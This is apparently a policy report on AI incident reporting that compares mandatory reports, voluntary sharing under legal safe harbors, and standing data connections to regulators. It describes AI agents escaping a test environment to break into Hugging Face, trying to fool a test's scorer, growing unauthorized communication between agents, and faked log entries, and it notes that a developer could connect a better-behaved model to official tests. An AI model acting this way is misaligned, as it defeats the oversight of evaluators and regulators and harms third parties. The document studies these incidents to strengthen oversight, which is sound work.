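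The rule never took effect. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and in February 2026 a tracker of federal regulations still listed no final rule for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. Because a president had issued the instruction, his successor could cancel it alone. The state laws passed since then are harder to undo because a legislature would have to repeal them.

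### What a report should contain and what it should cover

Two proposals from 2025 focused on incidents. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, set out what a compulsory report should contain. Dixon and Frase compared twelve databases and documents on AI harm with reporting systems in transport, health care and cybersecurity, and found that none of the twelve covered everything they thought necessary.

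The proposed report form would record whether harm occurred or nearly occurred, along with its type, severity and contributing factors. It would also cover the circumstances, the safeguards already in place, the people and companies involved, the company's response and an assessment of the ethical impact. The company would have to attach technical documents, such as a model card (a standard description of a model, its intended use and its test results) and a datasheet on the training data. Investigators need these details to find causes, and databases built from news stories rarely have them.

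The California Report, by Bommasani and colleagues, argues for a reporting system. They expect it to reveal harms nobody thought to list in advance, encourage companies to fix faults before a costly accident, and help government and industry coordinate. They also think it would be cheap compared with other regulation, because companies have to report only when something happens, and the paperwork can increase with severity. They think it would be difficult to define a reportable event, pay for staff to read and investigate the reports, and get companies to comply.

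Both proposals provide for reports from people other than developers. The California Report would require developers to report and let users report voluntarily. CSET's 2024 paper on "hybrid" reporting also included reports from journalists, watchdogs and the public.

The two proposals differ in scope. Bommasani and colleagues would start with a tightly defined set of harms from models already in use, then revise the list as reports came in. Dixon and Frase would make near misses reportable from the start, such as a driverless car failing to stop at a stop sign when the intersection is empty. Their definition also covers harm from developing AI, so it would apply to a developer's internal tests.

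An incident in 2026 supports extending compulsory reporting to models that are not yet in use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a reporting system limited to models in use might have missed it. The break-in also showed that testing can itself cause an incident. This weakens the California Report's suggestion that developers could earn an exemption from compulsory reporting by testing enough before release and publishing a summary.

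### From the first notice to the lessons

In GovAI's September 2026 brief, Zaheed Kara observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Together with the other proposals, the brief's seven recommendations describe a complete process from incident to repair.

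A compulsory scheme must first define which events trigger a report. GovAI would include near misses, because California officials judged that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold. It would also include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use, which would settle the dispute over whether the EU's research exemption covers them. Arnold and Llerena would choose events by how much people could learn from them. A company would report something unexpected, a sign of advanced capability in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or a failure of safety or security. The theft of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency revise the list, partly so that it could drop kinds of events once people understood them well.

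The company would then send a short first notice, which it can do only if it knows its own system was involved. In July, OpenAI took nine days to learn this. A deadline that starts at discovery does not address that delay, but GovAI's recommendation for more reliable attribution of agents does.

A fuller report would follow. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know after a case like this one:

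- how hard the test environment was to escape, and what instructions and incentives the agents had;
- how the models and their safeguards differed from the public versions;
- how long the company took to detect the breach and stop it, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it;
- whether any harm is continuing, and what will change before testing resumes.

GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve, so that others can check developers' answers. Article 55 has no such rule. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a voluntary proposal from a coalition of more than 120 organizations, under which participants would keep detailed records of agents' mishaps. But a company with embarrassing logs could decline to participate.

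Unlike EU law, GovAI's proposal would require an independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. METR's inquiry showed the value of outside investigators, but the inquiry depended on OpenAI's invitation. CSET recommends a permanent investigative agency, and Dixon and Frase compare it to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. An agency with a legal right of entry would not have to worry, as METR did, about discouraging future invitations.

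GovAI also recommends testing safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports, because a legal duty to report does not remove a company's fear that its report will be used as evidence against it.

Under the last recommendation, developers would have to plan how to fix the failure once the investigation was over, someone would check that they had fixed it, and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry. The EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) treats frontier AI as a "security-critical" sector, like aviation and civilian nuclear power, and would keep a government agency involved after the company reports an incident. The California Report suggests that agencies could pass anonymized findings to other developers. For example, any company training agents would want to check for the rise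 in unauthorized communication that OpenAI found after the attack.

A wider duty might also have helped OpenAI before the attack. If the law had required OpenAI to report the internet access seen in late May, someone there would have had to collect the facts and sign a report. The leaders handling the July 5 outage would then have had a record to consult, even if no regulator had read it in time.

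### Would authorities drown in trivial reports?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would burden companies and collect information of little use. He prefers to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. Supporters of compulsory reporting accept part of this objection. Bommasani and colleagues warn that overly broad criteria in other fields have sometimes buried useful reports among unhelpful ones, so they would start with narrow criteria.

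Dixon and Frase limit the number of mandatory reports by separating near misses from hazards, which are unsafe conditions that have not yet led to an event. An unnoticed route from a test environment to the internet would be a hazard, and reporting it would be voluntary. If an agent used the route and somebody stopped it before it did harm, the company would have to report the near miss.

Proposals differ on whether reporting near misses should be compulsory. Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, proposed compulsory reporting for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and voluntary reporting for near misses and operational failures. This would keep the number of reports down, but reporting the Hugging Face break-in would probably have been voluntary too.

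Arnold and Llerena have a better answer. The law would require only a brief report for a wide range of events and detailed disclosures for a narrower class. Companies could also combine and anonymize reports.

There are few enough frontier developers for compulsory reporting to be manageable. If 15 companies each reported 80 losses of control during testing, roughly the number California alleges at OpenAI, an authority would receive 1,200 short notices, which a small team could read. The number would rise quickly if the law required a separate report for each suspicious action, so one report should cover a whole episode. Requiring every deployer to report near misses would be much harder to manage, and GovAI's recommendations are about frontier developers.

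Sorting events into tiers also requires an agreed measure of severity. Dixon and Frase list factors such as how many people the event affected, how long the harm lasted and whether anyone can repair it, but they leave the rating scale to later work. Until an authority writes one, companies will have to decide each event's tier themselves, as companies in Europe now decide which incidents count as "serious".

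Thierer also warned that reports could lead to lawsuits. Jeanmarie replied that a company that took part in reporting, learned from other companies' incidents and made improvements would have evidence that it had acted reasonably. That defense is much weaker for a company that reported a fault and then failed to fix it. A company that fears this has a reason to report as little as the law allows, or to test less thoroughly so that it finds fewer faults.

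## The case for voluntary sharing under legal protection

Supporters of voluntary sharing agree that companies keep quiet because they fear the consequences of speaking, but they would remove those consequences rather than penalize silence. They expect that when a company must report, its lawyers will write a report that satisfies the law but explains little. If the company reports by choice and knows that nobody can use the report against it, its engineers can say what went wrong.

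### What a candid report can cost

A negligence claim depends largely on what a company knew and how it responded, and a useful incident report covers both. Other developers can learn from OpenAI's account of the warning signs it missed before the Hugging Face break-in, but a plaintiff could use the same account to argue that OpenAI was negligent.

A report can also help prosecutors. Fischer and Presta explain that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. That is hard to show when an AI system acted by itself. Arnold and Llerena want officials to see the instructions and incentives a developer gave its agents, and a prosecutor would want the same material as evidence of intent. The law is also unsettled. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, describes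 a debate over whether to hold AI companies liable under that Act, under Federal Trade Commission rules or under new federal laws. Until that debate is resolved, a company cannot know how much liability a candid report might create.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI could make lawyers more cautious about sharing information, because the state's count of losses of control came from the company. But the state also complains that OpenAI withheld details, so the case is just as much a warning against giving incomplete answers.

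### Objections to fixed duties

Statutory rules can become outdated quickly. The states' definition of a critical safety incident, for example, did not clearly cover the agents that escaped in 2026. Companies that share by agreement can start reporting a new kind of failure as soon as they recognize it, whereas a legislature may need a year to add it. This objection applies more to definitions fixed by statute than to compulsory reporting, since an agency could revise the list of reportable incidents, as Arnold and Llerena propose.

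Overlapping reporting duties take up staff time during an emergency. Suppose that in 2027 a developer loses control of an agent, which breaks into a hospital, injures a patient and exposes medical records. The developer could owe reports to New York, Illinois, California and the EU's AI Office on different deadlines, and to investors if its shares trade publicly. The people who can answer the questions are also the ones trying to contain the agent. Pearl (2026), in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, argues that AI-driven compliance has made these inefficiencies matter less than ever. Software can draft several versions of a notice, but someone who understands the event still has to check them. A single report accepted by every authority would solve most of this problem, and it could still be compulsory.

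A third objection is that mandatory reports could expose trade secrets. To explain why an agent misbehaved, a developer may have to describe training methods and safeguards that rivals would like to copy. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a company can have a property right in trade secrets it gives to a regulator, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. But the Court also allowed the government to require safety data as a condition of selling a pesticide. The decision therefore supports keeping reports strictly confidential more than it supports making them voluntary.

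The First Amendment to the US Constitution also limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts accept compulsory disclosure of plain facts more readily than compulsory statements of opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that a compulsory assessment of "catastrophic risk" is also an opinion on a disputed question. The argument is much weaker against a requirement to report confidentially when an agent escaped and which systems it entered. The AI company xAI raised both the trade-secret and the speech objections in December 2025, when it sued California over a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

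### How the 2015 Act protects sharing

The leading American model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), the Act lets companies and other organizations outside the federal government share two kinds of information with one another or with the government. A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to identify or describe a threat, such as the address an attack came from or the flaw it exploited. A "defensive measure" is a technique or tool for detecting or stopping the threat. Sharing must serve a cybersecurity purpose, and the company must first remove personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat.

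The Act removes several kinds of legal exposure, each with limits:

| Exposure | What the Act removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Claims over monitoring systems or sharing information as the Act permits | Claims over the breach itself and the damage it did |
| Public records | Requests for the shared information under federal and state disclosure laws | Anything the company publishes or files under another law |
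| Antitrust | Claims that rivals broke competition law by exchanging indicators or helping one another against a threat | Price fixing, dividing up markets and exchanging competitive plans |
| Regulation | Use of the shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities or take enforcement action over them | Use in developing cybersecurity rules; evidence that regulators obtain elsewhere |
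| Trade secrets | The risk that giving information to the government waives legal protection for it | The risk that a recipient leaks it |

Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, notes that the Act shields defensive monitoring from wiretapping and surveillance rules. This protection matters because a company has to monitor its network before it has anything to share.

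The Act protects sharing itself, but not the conduct that made sharing necessary. Hugging Face could have used it in July to send other companies the traces its intruder left, and OpenAI could have used it to pass on software flaws its models had found. But the Act would not have stopped Hugging Face from suing OpenAI over the break-in. It also does not clearly cover other information that AI safety researchers want, such as why the agents tried to fool the test's scorer or how unauthorized communication grew during training, because Congress wrote it for traces of attacks rather than for facts about how a model behaves and how a developer trained it.

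Some supporters therefore want a broader law. In July 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued that companies would hesitate to contribute to Gold Eagle, a federal effort to share AI-related vulnerabilities, if disclosure exposed them to liability, antitrust concerns or reputational damage (FDD, 2026). It said Congress should write safe harbors comparable to those in the 2015 Act. No statute can protect a company's reputation, though confidentiality helps.

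Legal protection can keep a company's report of a failure out of court, which leaves an injured person free to prove the case with other evidence. It can also excuse the failure itself, which makes the injured person bear the loss. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, from the privacy organization EPIC, objects to this second kind of protection. It criticizes a Senate proposal that would limit both the liability of major technology firms and the states' power to take action against them. The case for voluntary sharing requires only the first kind, although companies have an obvious interest in asking for both.

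### A law that keeps expiring

The 2015 Act is temporary, and Congress has renewed it only for short periods. It will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress acts. On December 8 the House introduced a bipartisan spending bill that would extend the Act again and fund the government until March 19, according to Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*. The House had not yet passed the bill. The Act has lapsed "a handful" of times in the last two years according to Matishak, but only twice according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

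Few people in the dispute oppose sharing itself. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal. Senator Rand Paul, the outgoing chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, has been the main obstacle because he wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Democrats will control the committee next year.

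If the Act lapsed, sharing would remain legal, and information that companies had already shared under it would stay protected. But each new exchange would again raise the questions about lawsuits, surveillance rules and antitrust that the Act had settled, and Constantin expects that lawyers could veto the sharing of threat data. Repeated expiry also discourages companies from building permanent systems around the Act. In October 2025, CSC 2.0 (2025), the successor to a congressional commission on cybersecurity, wrote that weaker liability protections and lapsed contracts had strained trust between government and industry. Supporters of voluntary sharing criticize mandates for being slow to change, but voluntary sharing depends on legal protections that Congress has let expire more than once.

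### Sharing among companies

AI developers already have a private agreement. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced it in 2025, and the signers include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities and flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security;
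- threats involving unauthorized access to frontier models or manipulation of them;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society.

The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. For those risks, it covers information that the state laws miss, because members can describe a worrying capability before anyone is hurt. In June 2026, OpenAI could have warned the other members that its agents were finding unauthorized ways onto the internet. The warning would not necessarily have reached Hugging Face, which is not among the members the institute names. The institute also found it unclear how the agreement works in practice and how members use it, so outsiders cannot tell how often members warn one another.

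A sharing center could include more companies. Some industries in the United States have run such centers, called information sharing and analysis centers, since the late 1990s. A member sends the center a report of an attack or a flaw. The center's staff check it, remove the member's name if asked, combine it with other reports and send the other members a warning, marked to show who else may see it. A bank can warn its rivals this way without revealing that it was the victim. An AI center could admit small developers, deployers and hosting companies such as Hugging Face. If the center had few members, though, removing a developer's name would protect it less, because rivals might guess which company trains agents in the way the warning describes.

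The federal government has taken some steps toward such a center. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reports that an executive order of June 2 created a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to advanced models before release, and called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The Treasury leads the clearinghouse, which appears designed to find software flaws across federal agencies and critical infrastructure and coordinate repairs, according to *What You Need to Know About the New AI Executive Order* by HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting software flaws. HackerOne compares the clearinghouse to an AI sharing center recommended in the administration's AI Action Plan. In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information on vulnerabilities, as Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity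 Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported. The clearinghouse and the group deal mainly with software flaws, so it is not clear that either would handle a case in which an AI agent deceived its developer.

In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society identified and ranked areas for work on AI security. They ranked dedicated, trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons second in importance, behind only a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI. These systems ranked sixth for cost-effectiveness, perhaps because they take more effort to build than the online library of security resources that ranked first.

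Some of the authors work for companies that sell security testing or monitoring of AI agents, but their disclosed interests are more relevant to other items in the ranking, such as audits. The ranking supports sharing but doesn't show whether it should be voluntary. Gekker and colleagues also want the government to share classified threat intelligence with AI companies. That would give companies a reason to take part, because a developer cannot learn from its own logs what a foreign intelligence service is planning.

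### Washington asks for reports

In the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration asked AI companies for much more information without proposing a law to require it. On September 29 several of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Fischer and Presta list OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia as signers, and say they committed to four layers of controls and audits. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

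A few days later the White House launched the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation could work if the industry collaborated with the government and others.

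The task force soon took a firmer tone. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October it told AI companies to report any rogue behavior involving their products and remedy it immediately. It was responding to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it until mid-February to decide how the government should handle AI. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

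Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official and a vice chair of the task force, has the job of building a reporting system. Stan writes that it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions) and other problems. On November 12 Michael described progress on national standards for developers' reports, but EconoTimes notes that the task force adopted no rule or new legal protection. The task force had not published a definition of "rogue behavior" that a company could apply.

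The choice of official could affect companies' legal protection. The 2015 Act generally protects a company from lawsuits over sharing information with the federal government only if the information goes through a process run by the Department of Homeland Security. The president may designate an additional channel, but not one in the Defense Department. Reports sent directly to Michael's department might lack that protection, so his system would need to route them through Homeland Security or another permitted agency. Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency is not on the task force, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

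### Who gets 12 months of flexibility

In November the task force recommended that federal agencies give at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, summarized the recommendation in a newsletter relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The proposal would limit regulatory liability for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks, further protect critical infrastructure operators from punitive regulatory action, and clarify reporting requirements and reduce duplication.

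On the CSIS reading, the main beneficiaries are victims, such as a bank that an AI system has attacked. Marchive (2026), in *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix*, instead reads it as encouragement to regulators not to punish AI companies whose own models carry out attacks. The CSIS reading better fits the November 12 meeting, where the task force discussed legal reassurance for banks, energy firms and emergency services, and treated reporting standards for AI developers as a separate subject.

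Still, a developer could claim to have suffered a cybersecurity incident as well as caused one. OpenAI could do so because its agents compromised parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. If it reported voluntarily and in good faith, the general wording might cover it. A developer that reported only deceptive behavior in a test, with no security breach, would have a much weaker claim.

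The recommendation does not bind the agencies it addresses, let alone states or private plaintiffs. California could still pursue its lawsuit, and companies would still have to comply with state law, securities law and the EU's AI Act. "Flexibility" could mean a smaller fine, a later deadline or no enforcement at all, and each agency would have to decide which.

A presidential memorandum in December went further, telling federal agencies to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats and ease companies' liability, according to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026). *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), drawing on a Bloomberg report, says agencies must review their policies so that they can limit the liability of people and companies who report to repair or prevent damage. This includes reports of incidents that no current law requires anyone to disclose.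 An official said companies would remain responsible for dealing with an incident and preventing another.

The memorandum gives agencies 12 months to act, whereas November's recommendation was for at least 12 months of relief. A company that reports in January 2027 may therefore be dealing with an agency that has not yet changed its policy. The president can direct federal agencies in this way, but only Congress can amend the 2015 Act or block private lawsuits under federal or state law.

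### Whether cooperation is still voluntary

The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael threatened companies that refuse to cooperate with export controls and other measures the executive branch can take by itself. Export controls can stop a company from selling a product abroad, which could cost a developer with customers around the world far more than the maximum fine under California's law.

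Companies have reason to take the threat seriously. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, recounts that in February the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract limits on using its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. The Commerce Department later restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which raised questions about whether the feud played a part, though the administration's allies denied it. Anthropic would now send reports about its failures to a system built by an official of the department it had fought.

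In the 2015 Act, Congress used "voluntary" to mean that a company could decline to share information without the government punishing it. The Act imposes no liability on companies that choose not to take part. It also does not authorize federal agencies to require information from a company or to make contracts conditional on sharing threat indicators. These provisions limit only what the Act itself permits, so they do not prohibit export controls imposed under another law.

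The October demand fails that test if the government is prepared to carry out Michael's threat, because a company that reports for fear of losing foreign sales is responding to a penalty, even though no statute sets the amount. The company can still legally refuse, since no federal statute requires the report, and it could challenge retaliation in court, as Anthropic did. It also keeps some control over what it says.

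This arrangement lacks the main advantages of both a mandate and protected sharing. A mandate would specify what companies must report and by when, limit the penalty and give them a right of appeal. Protected sharing would let them share information without supplying evidence against themselves. Under the October demand, a company has to guess what counts as rogue behavior and report it to officials who have threatened the industry, before agencies have decided how much protection to give. The flexibility recommended in November would apply only to voluntary reports, so a company might have to argue that a report it sent under threat was voluntary.

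## The case for standing data connections between companies and regulators

Compulsory and voluntary reports both depend on someone at a company noticing an event and deciding that it should be reported. Supporters of standing access want authorities to have data that do not depend on that decision. No AI law in the EU or the United States yet requires a standing data connection. The European Commission can demand technical access to a model, but only for a particular evaluation.

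### What event reports miss

Neither EU nor state law would have required OpenAI to report the unauthorized internet access that its staff saw in late May 2026. A daily count of such connections would have included it whether or not anyone thought it important, provided OpenAI's software had logged it.

Event reports are even less suited to gradual changes. Unauthorized communication between OpenAI's agents rose without any single message making the rise an incident, but an official who received a weekly figure could have seen the rise and asked about it.

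Some patterns are visible only in data from several companies. Suppose five developers each see two agents a month escape through the same flaw in a popular piece of software. Each developer might treat its two cases as oddities, but an authority receiving data from all five would see ten. Routine data would also show how much AI systems are used, which incident counts do not.

But officials can rarely tell from a figure alone why it changed. Alerts may rise because agents misbehave more, because the company has improved its detection or because it is running more tests. Officials would still have to ask which of these happened, so routine data can prompt an event report or an inquiry but cannot replace one.

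### What the proposals would collect

Researchers have proposed several ways to give authorities regular information. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments link data on AI use with data on the harm AI causes. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registers of the most capable models. *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability* (Buckley, Byrne and colleagues) proposes an open global standard for exchanging information about AI systems.

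| Proposal | Data | Who supplies them | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked monitoring (Stein and colleagues) | Amount of use by sector and region, purposes, use of tools such as web browsers, refused requests, closed accounts, incidents | Companies that host models and companies that build applications on them | Regular streams of totals or specific requests, with no fixed interval |
| National registry (McKernon and colleagues) | Developer's identity, model size, computing power, training data, security measures, test results | Developers | Before public release, then a review twice a year |
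| Global standard (Buckley and colleagues) | Shared identifiers, descriptions of systems, scores on standardized tests | Developers and deployers | At registration, then as each national office decides |

Linked monitoring is the closest of the three to a continuous feed. Suppose a hosting company's figures show that hospitals have doubled their use of a model, an application developer's figures show that most of those hospitals use it to write discharge notes, and hospitals report more dosing errors. None of these facts alone would justify an investigation, but officials who had all three would know where to look. Stein and colleagues also give the example of employers that screen job applicants with the same few AI systems. A bias in one system could then exclude the same people from many jobs, and no employer could discover this from its own records.

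In a similar arrangement, Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and the Digital Economy Act 2017 allows it to require data from businesses. Stein and colleagues consider voluntary supply more flexible, but warn that the companies willing to cooperate may not be representative. They think compulsion may be essential for safety-critical information.

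Their plan has two large gaps. People can run freely downloadable models on their own hardware, where no hosting company can count the use. The plan also covers models only after deployment, so it would have missed OpenAI's internal tests.

The registry would also have missed the unreleased model involved in those tests, because developers would have to register a model only before releasing it publicly. McKernon and colleagues deliberately keep the burden low by setting the threshold just above the most capable models of 2024 and asking mainly for information developers already have. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, and developers that failed to register could lose sales as well as face a fine based on their turnover.

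At first, developers would use the registry to disclose which safety indicators they track, what level triggers a response and when they would alert the authorities. The registry would not yet let governments monitor deployed systems directly, but it would help prepare for a live connection, because an authority needs to know which model a figure describes and what the company was measuring.

McKernon and colleagues found that the registries of 2024 held much less information. China's registry, announced in 2021, collects basic details and a self-assessment within 10 days of an algorithm's publication. The EU's planned database of high-risk systems would serve mainly as a contact directory.

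Buckley and colleagues address a problem that national registries create for developers selling in many countries. They propose giving each company and system an identifier that every national registry would recognize, similar to the Legal Entity Identifier that the finance industry uses for companies. Countries could add their own fields to a common model, as they do with XBRL, the format many companies use for financial filings.

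Their standard would also allow automatic testing. An authority's server would send questions to a developer's model and score the answers. The developer would know the test's purpose and structure but not the questions. The authority's own measurement would be better evidence than a score the company chose to report. A developer could still connect a better-behaved version of its model to the test. Volkswagen similarly used software to cheat emissions tests, and McKernon and colleagues put its fine at $4.3 billion.

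A standing data connection needs records that software can read. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a standard "manifest" for each AI system that software could check and compare across countries. They expect it to spread through purchasing rules, as machine-readable lists of software components did after a US executive order. Governments could apply such rules to their suppliers without a new statute, but the rules would not cover a developer's unreleased models.

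### How one record would pass through the system

The proposals focus more on institutions and data than on engineering. A working connection would need nine parts, and one hypothetical record shows what each does. Suppose a developer tests agents on June 14 and its software records 40,000 runs and 62 unauthorized connections to outside addresses.

The authority has already checked who the developer is and assigned identifiers to it and its models. The developer signs each record with a secret digital key, and the authority holds the matching public key. If someone steals the secret key, the authority can cancel it.

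**Endpoint.** Shortly after midnight, the developer's software sends the signed record over an encrypted link to a fixed network address, called an endpoint.

The authority's server verifies the signature and checks the record against the schema. It would reject a record with no date or a negative number of connections, but it cannot determine whether 62 is the true number.

The server returns a receipt that shows when the record arrived and carries the authority's signature. The developer can then prove that it filed on time, and the authority cannot deny having the information. News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had reported its agents' takeover of a German wiki, and a signed receipt would have settled the question.

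Two days later, the developer finds nine more connections in logs that arrived late. It sends a corrected version that gives the new total of 71 and explains the change. The first version stays on file, so an investigator can see what the authority knew on June 15.

**Tamper-evident log.** The server computes a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of each record combined with the fingerprint before it:

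fingerprint of record *n* = H(record *n*, fingerprint of record *n* − 1)

H is a function that gives an entirely different result if one character of its input changes. If somebody later altered 62 to 6, that record's fingerprint and every later one would no longer match. The authority should regularly give the latest fingerprint to an outside body, because otherwise its own staff could alter a record and recompute the whole chain. The log proves only that nobody has changed a record since it arrived, not that the record was true, so it would have preserved the faked entries that METR found in OpenAI's transcripts along with the true ones.

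The law must specify how long each side keeps its data. Daily totals take up little space and could be kept for years. Detailed logs are bulkier and more sensitive, but a 30-day retention period would have let OpenAI delete its logs from late May before it connected its agents to Hugging Face on July 20. A six-month retention period, with a ban on deletion once an inquiry begins, would avoid this.

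Access to the data could be tiered. The public might see only that the model is registered. Other developers could see industry totals, the authority's analysts could see the 71 connections, and a few investigators could ask for the underlying logs.

An uptime target of 99.9% allows about nine hours of downtime a year, and a target of 99% allows about 88 hours. The 99% target is good enough for daily totals, since the developer's software can store them and resend them later. Urgent notices need a backup, which could be as simple as a staffed telephone line.

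### Sending data or answering queries

In this example the company sends totals to the authority, which can then compare companies immediately and still has the data if a company deletes its files. But officials must decide in advance which totals they want, and a central store of data from every developer would attract thieves.

If the authority could instead query logs held by the company, fewer copies would exist and officials could ask new questions. They could have searched all of OpenAI's logs for "PHASEONE", the label that METR's investigators understood only on their third visit. However, the company would run the system that answered the queries, so it could leave records out and infer from the queries what officials suspected.

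Query access also raises a constitutional problem in the United States. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show guest records to the police on demand, because hotels had no chance to contest a demand before a neutral decision-maker. The Court treats a few closely regulated industries differently, but AI developers could argue that theirs is not one of them. A law on query access would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge if it let companies contest unusual queries quickly.

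The two methods work better together. Each day the company could send its totals and a fingerprint of its detailed logs. The logs would stay on the company's servers. If officials later asked for them, they could check them against the fingerprint and detect any change since that day. This would remove most of the risk of later tampering without making the authority store millions of messages.

A private regulator could also do the querying. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments set the results they want, license private regulators and require companies to hire one. In their example, a private regulator of banks builds AI tools and requires regular automated sampling of each bank's transactions and AI systems. They think the public sector is unlikely to develop such tools.

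Clark works for Anthropic, which would have to hire one of these regulators. A regulator that competes for customers has a reason to be lenient, and McKernon and colleagues point out that reliance on private credit ratings contributed to the financial crisis of 2008. Hadfield and Clark propose that governments audit the private regulators to check that they achieve the required results. A government would need some data of its own to do that, so private regulators would reduce, but not eliminate, its need for a data connection.

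### The nuclear regulator's emergency link

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a compulsory data connection for decades. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, the agency received readings by phone. According to the NRC's 2022 guide *Emergency Response Data System*, the calls took too long and produced too many errors, and incorrect readings diverted experts from the real problem.

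Before choosing data for a new system, the agency decided that its main job in an emergency was to monitor the plant's operator and make sure that the operator gave sound advice on protecting people nearby. It therefore asked for readings on the reactor core and its cooling, the containment building, releases of radioactivity and the weather. Governments have not yet agreed on what an AI authority should do while a developer is trying to contain an agent, so nobody can yet say which data the authority needs.

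The NRC's *Emergency Response Data System* (1989), a letter to plant operators, described a voluntary connection carrying a limited set of readings. The NRC later required the connection at every operating power reactor except Big Rock Point, which could not supply enough data.

The connection has many of the parts an AI interface would need. A plant's computer requests a link, and the NRC's computer accepts or denies it. The plant then sends readings every 15 seconds, each with an identifier and a tag showing whether the value is good, suspect or missing. If the NRC's computer does not respond, the plant tries again every minute and contacts staff after five minutes. A second site takes over if the main one fails, and the NRC tests the link with each plant every quarter. State officials can see data only from plants whose emergency zones include part of their state.

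Nuclear plants use a common system even though their instruments vary. The NRC guide lists codes for 94 reactors, and a shared library records what each plant's readings mean. Plants must tell the agency at least 30 days before any hardware or software change that could affect the connection. AI developers change their systems far more often, so an AI interface would need a faster way to approve changes.

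However, the system still relies on the plant to notice and classify an event, which is the main problem with event reports. An operator must activate the link within an hour of declaring an "alert", the second-lowest of four emergency levels. The NRC cannot open the link itself, and the operator does not have to send readings from before it opened. The agency encourages plants to transmit all the time but does not require it. The nuclear system is good evidence that a regulator can standardize a connection across an industry, but weak evidence that such a connection reveals problems the companies have missed.

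### When missing data count against the company

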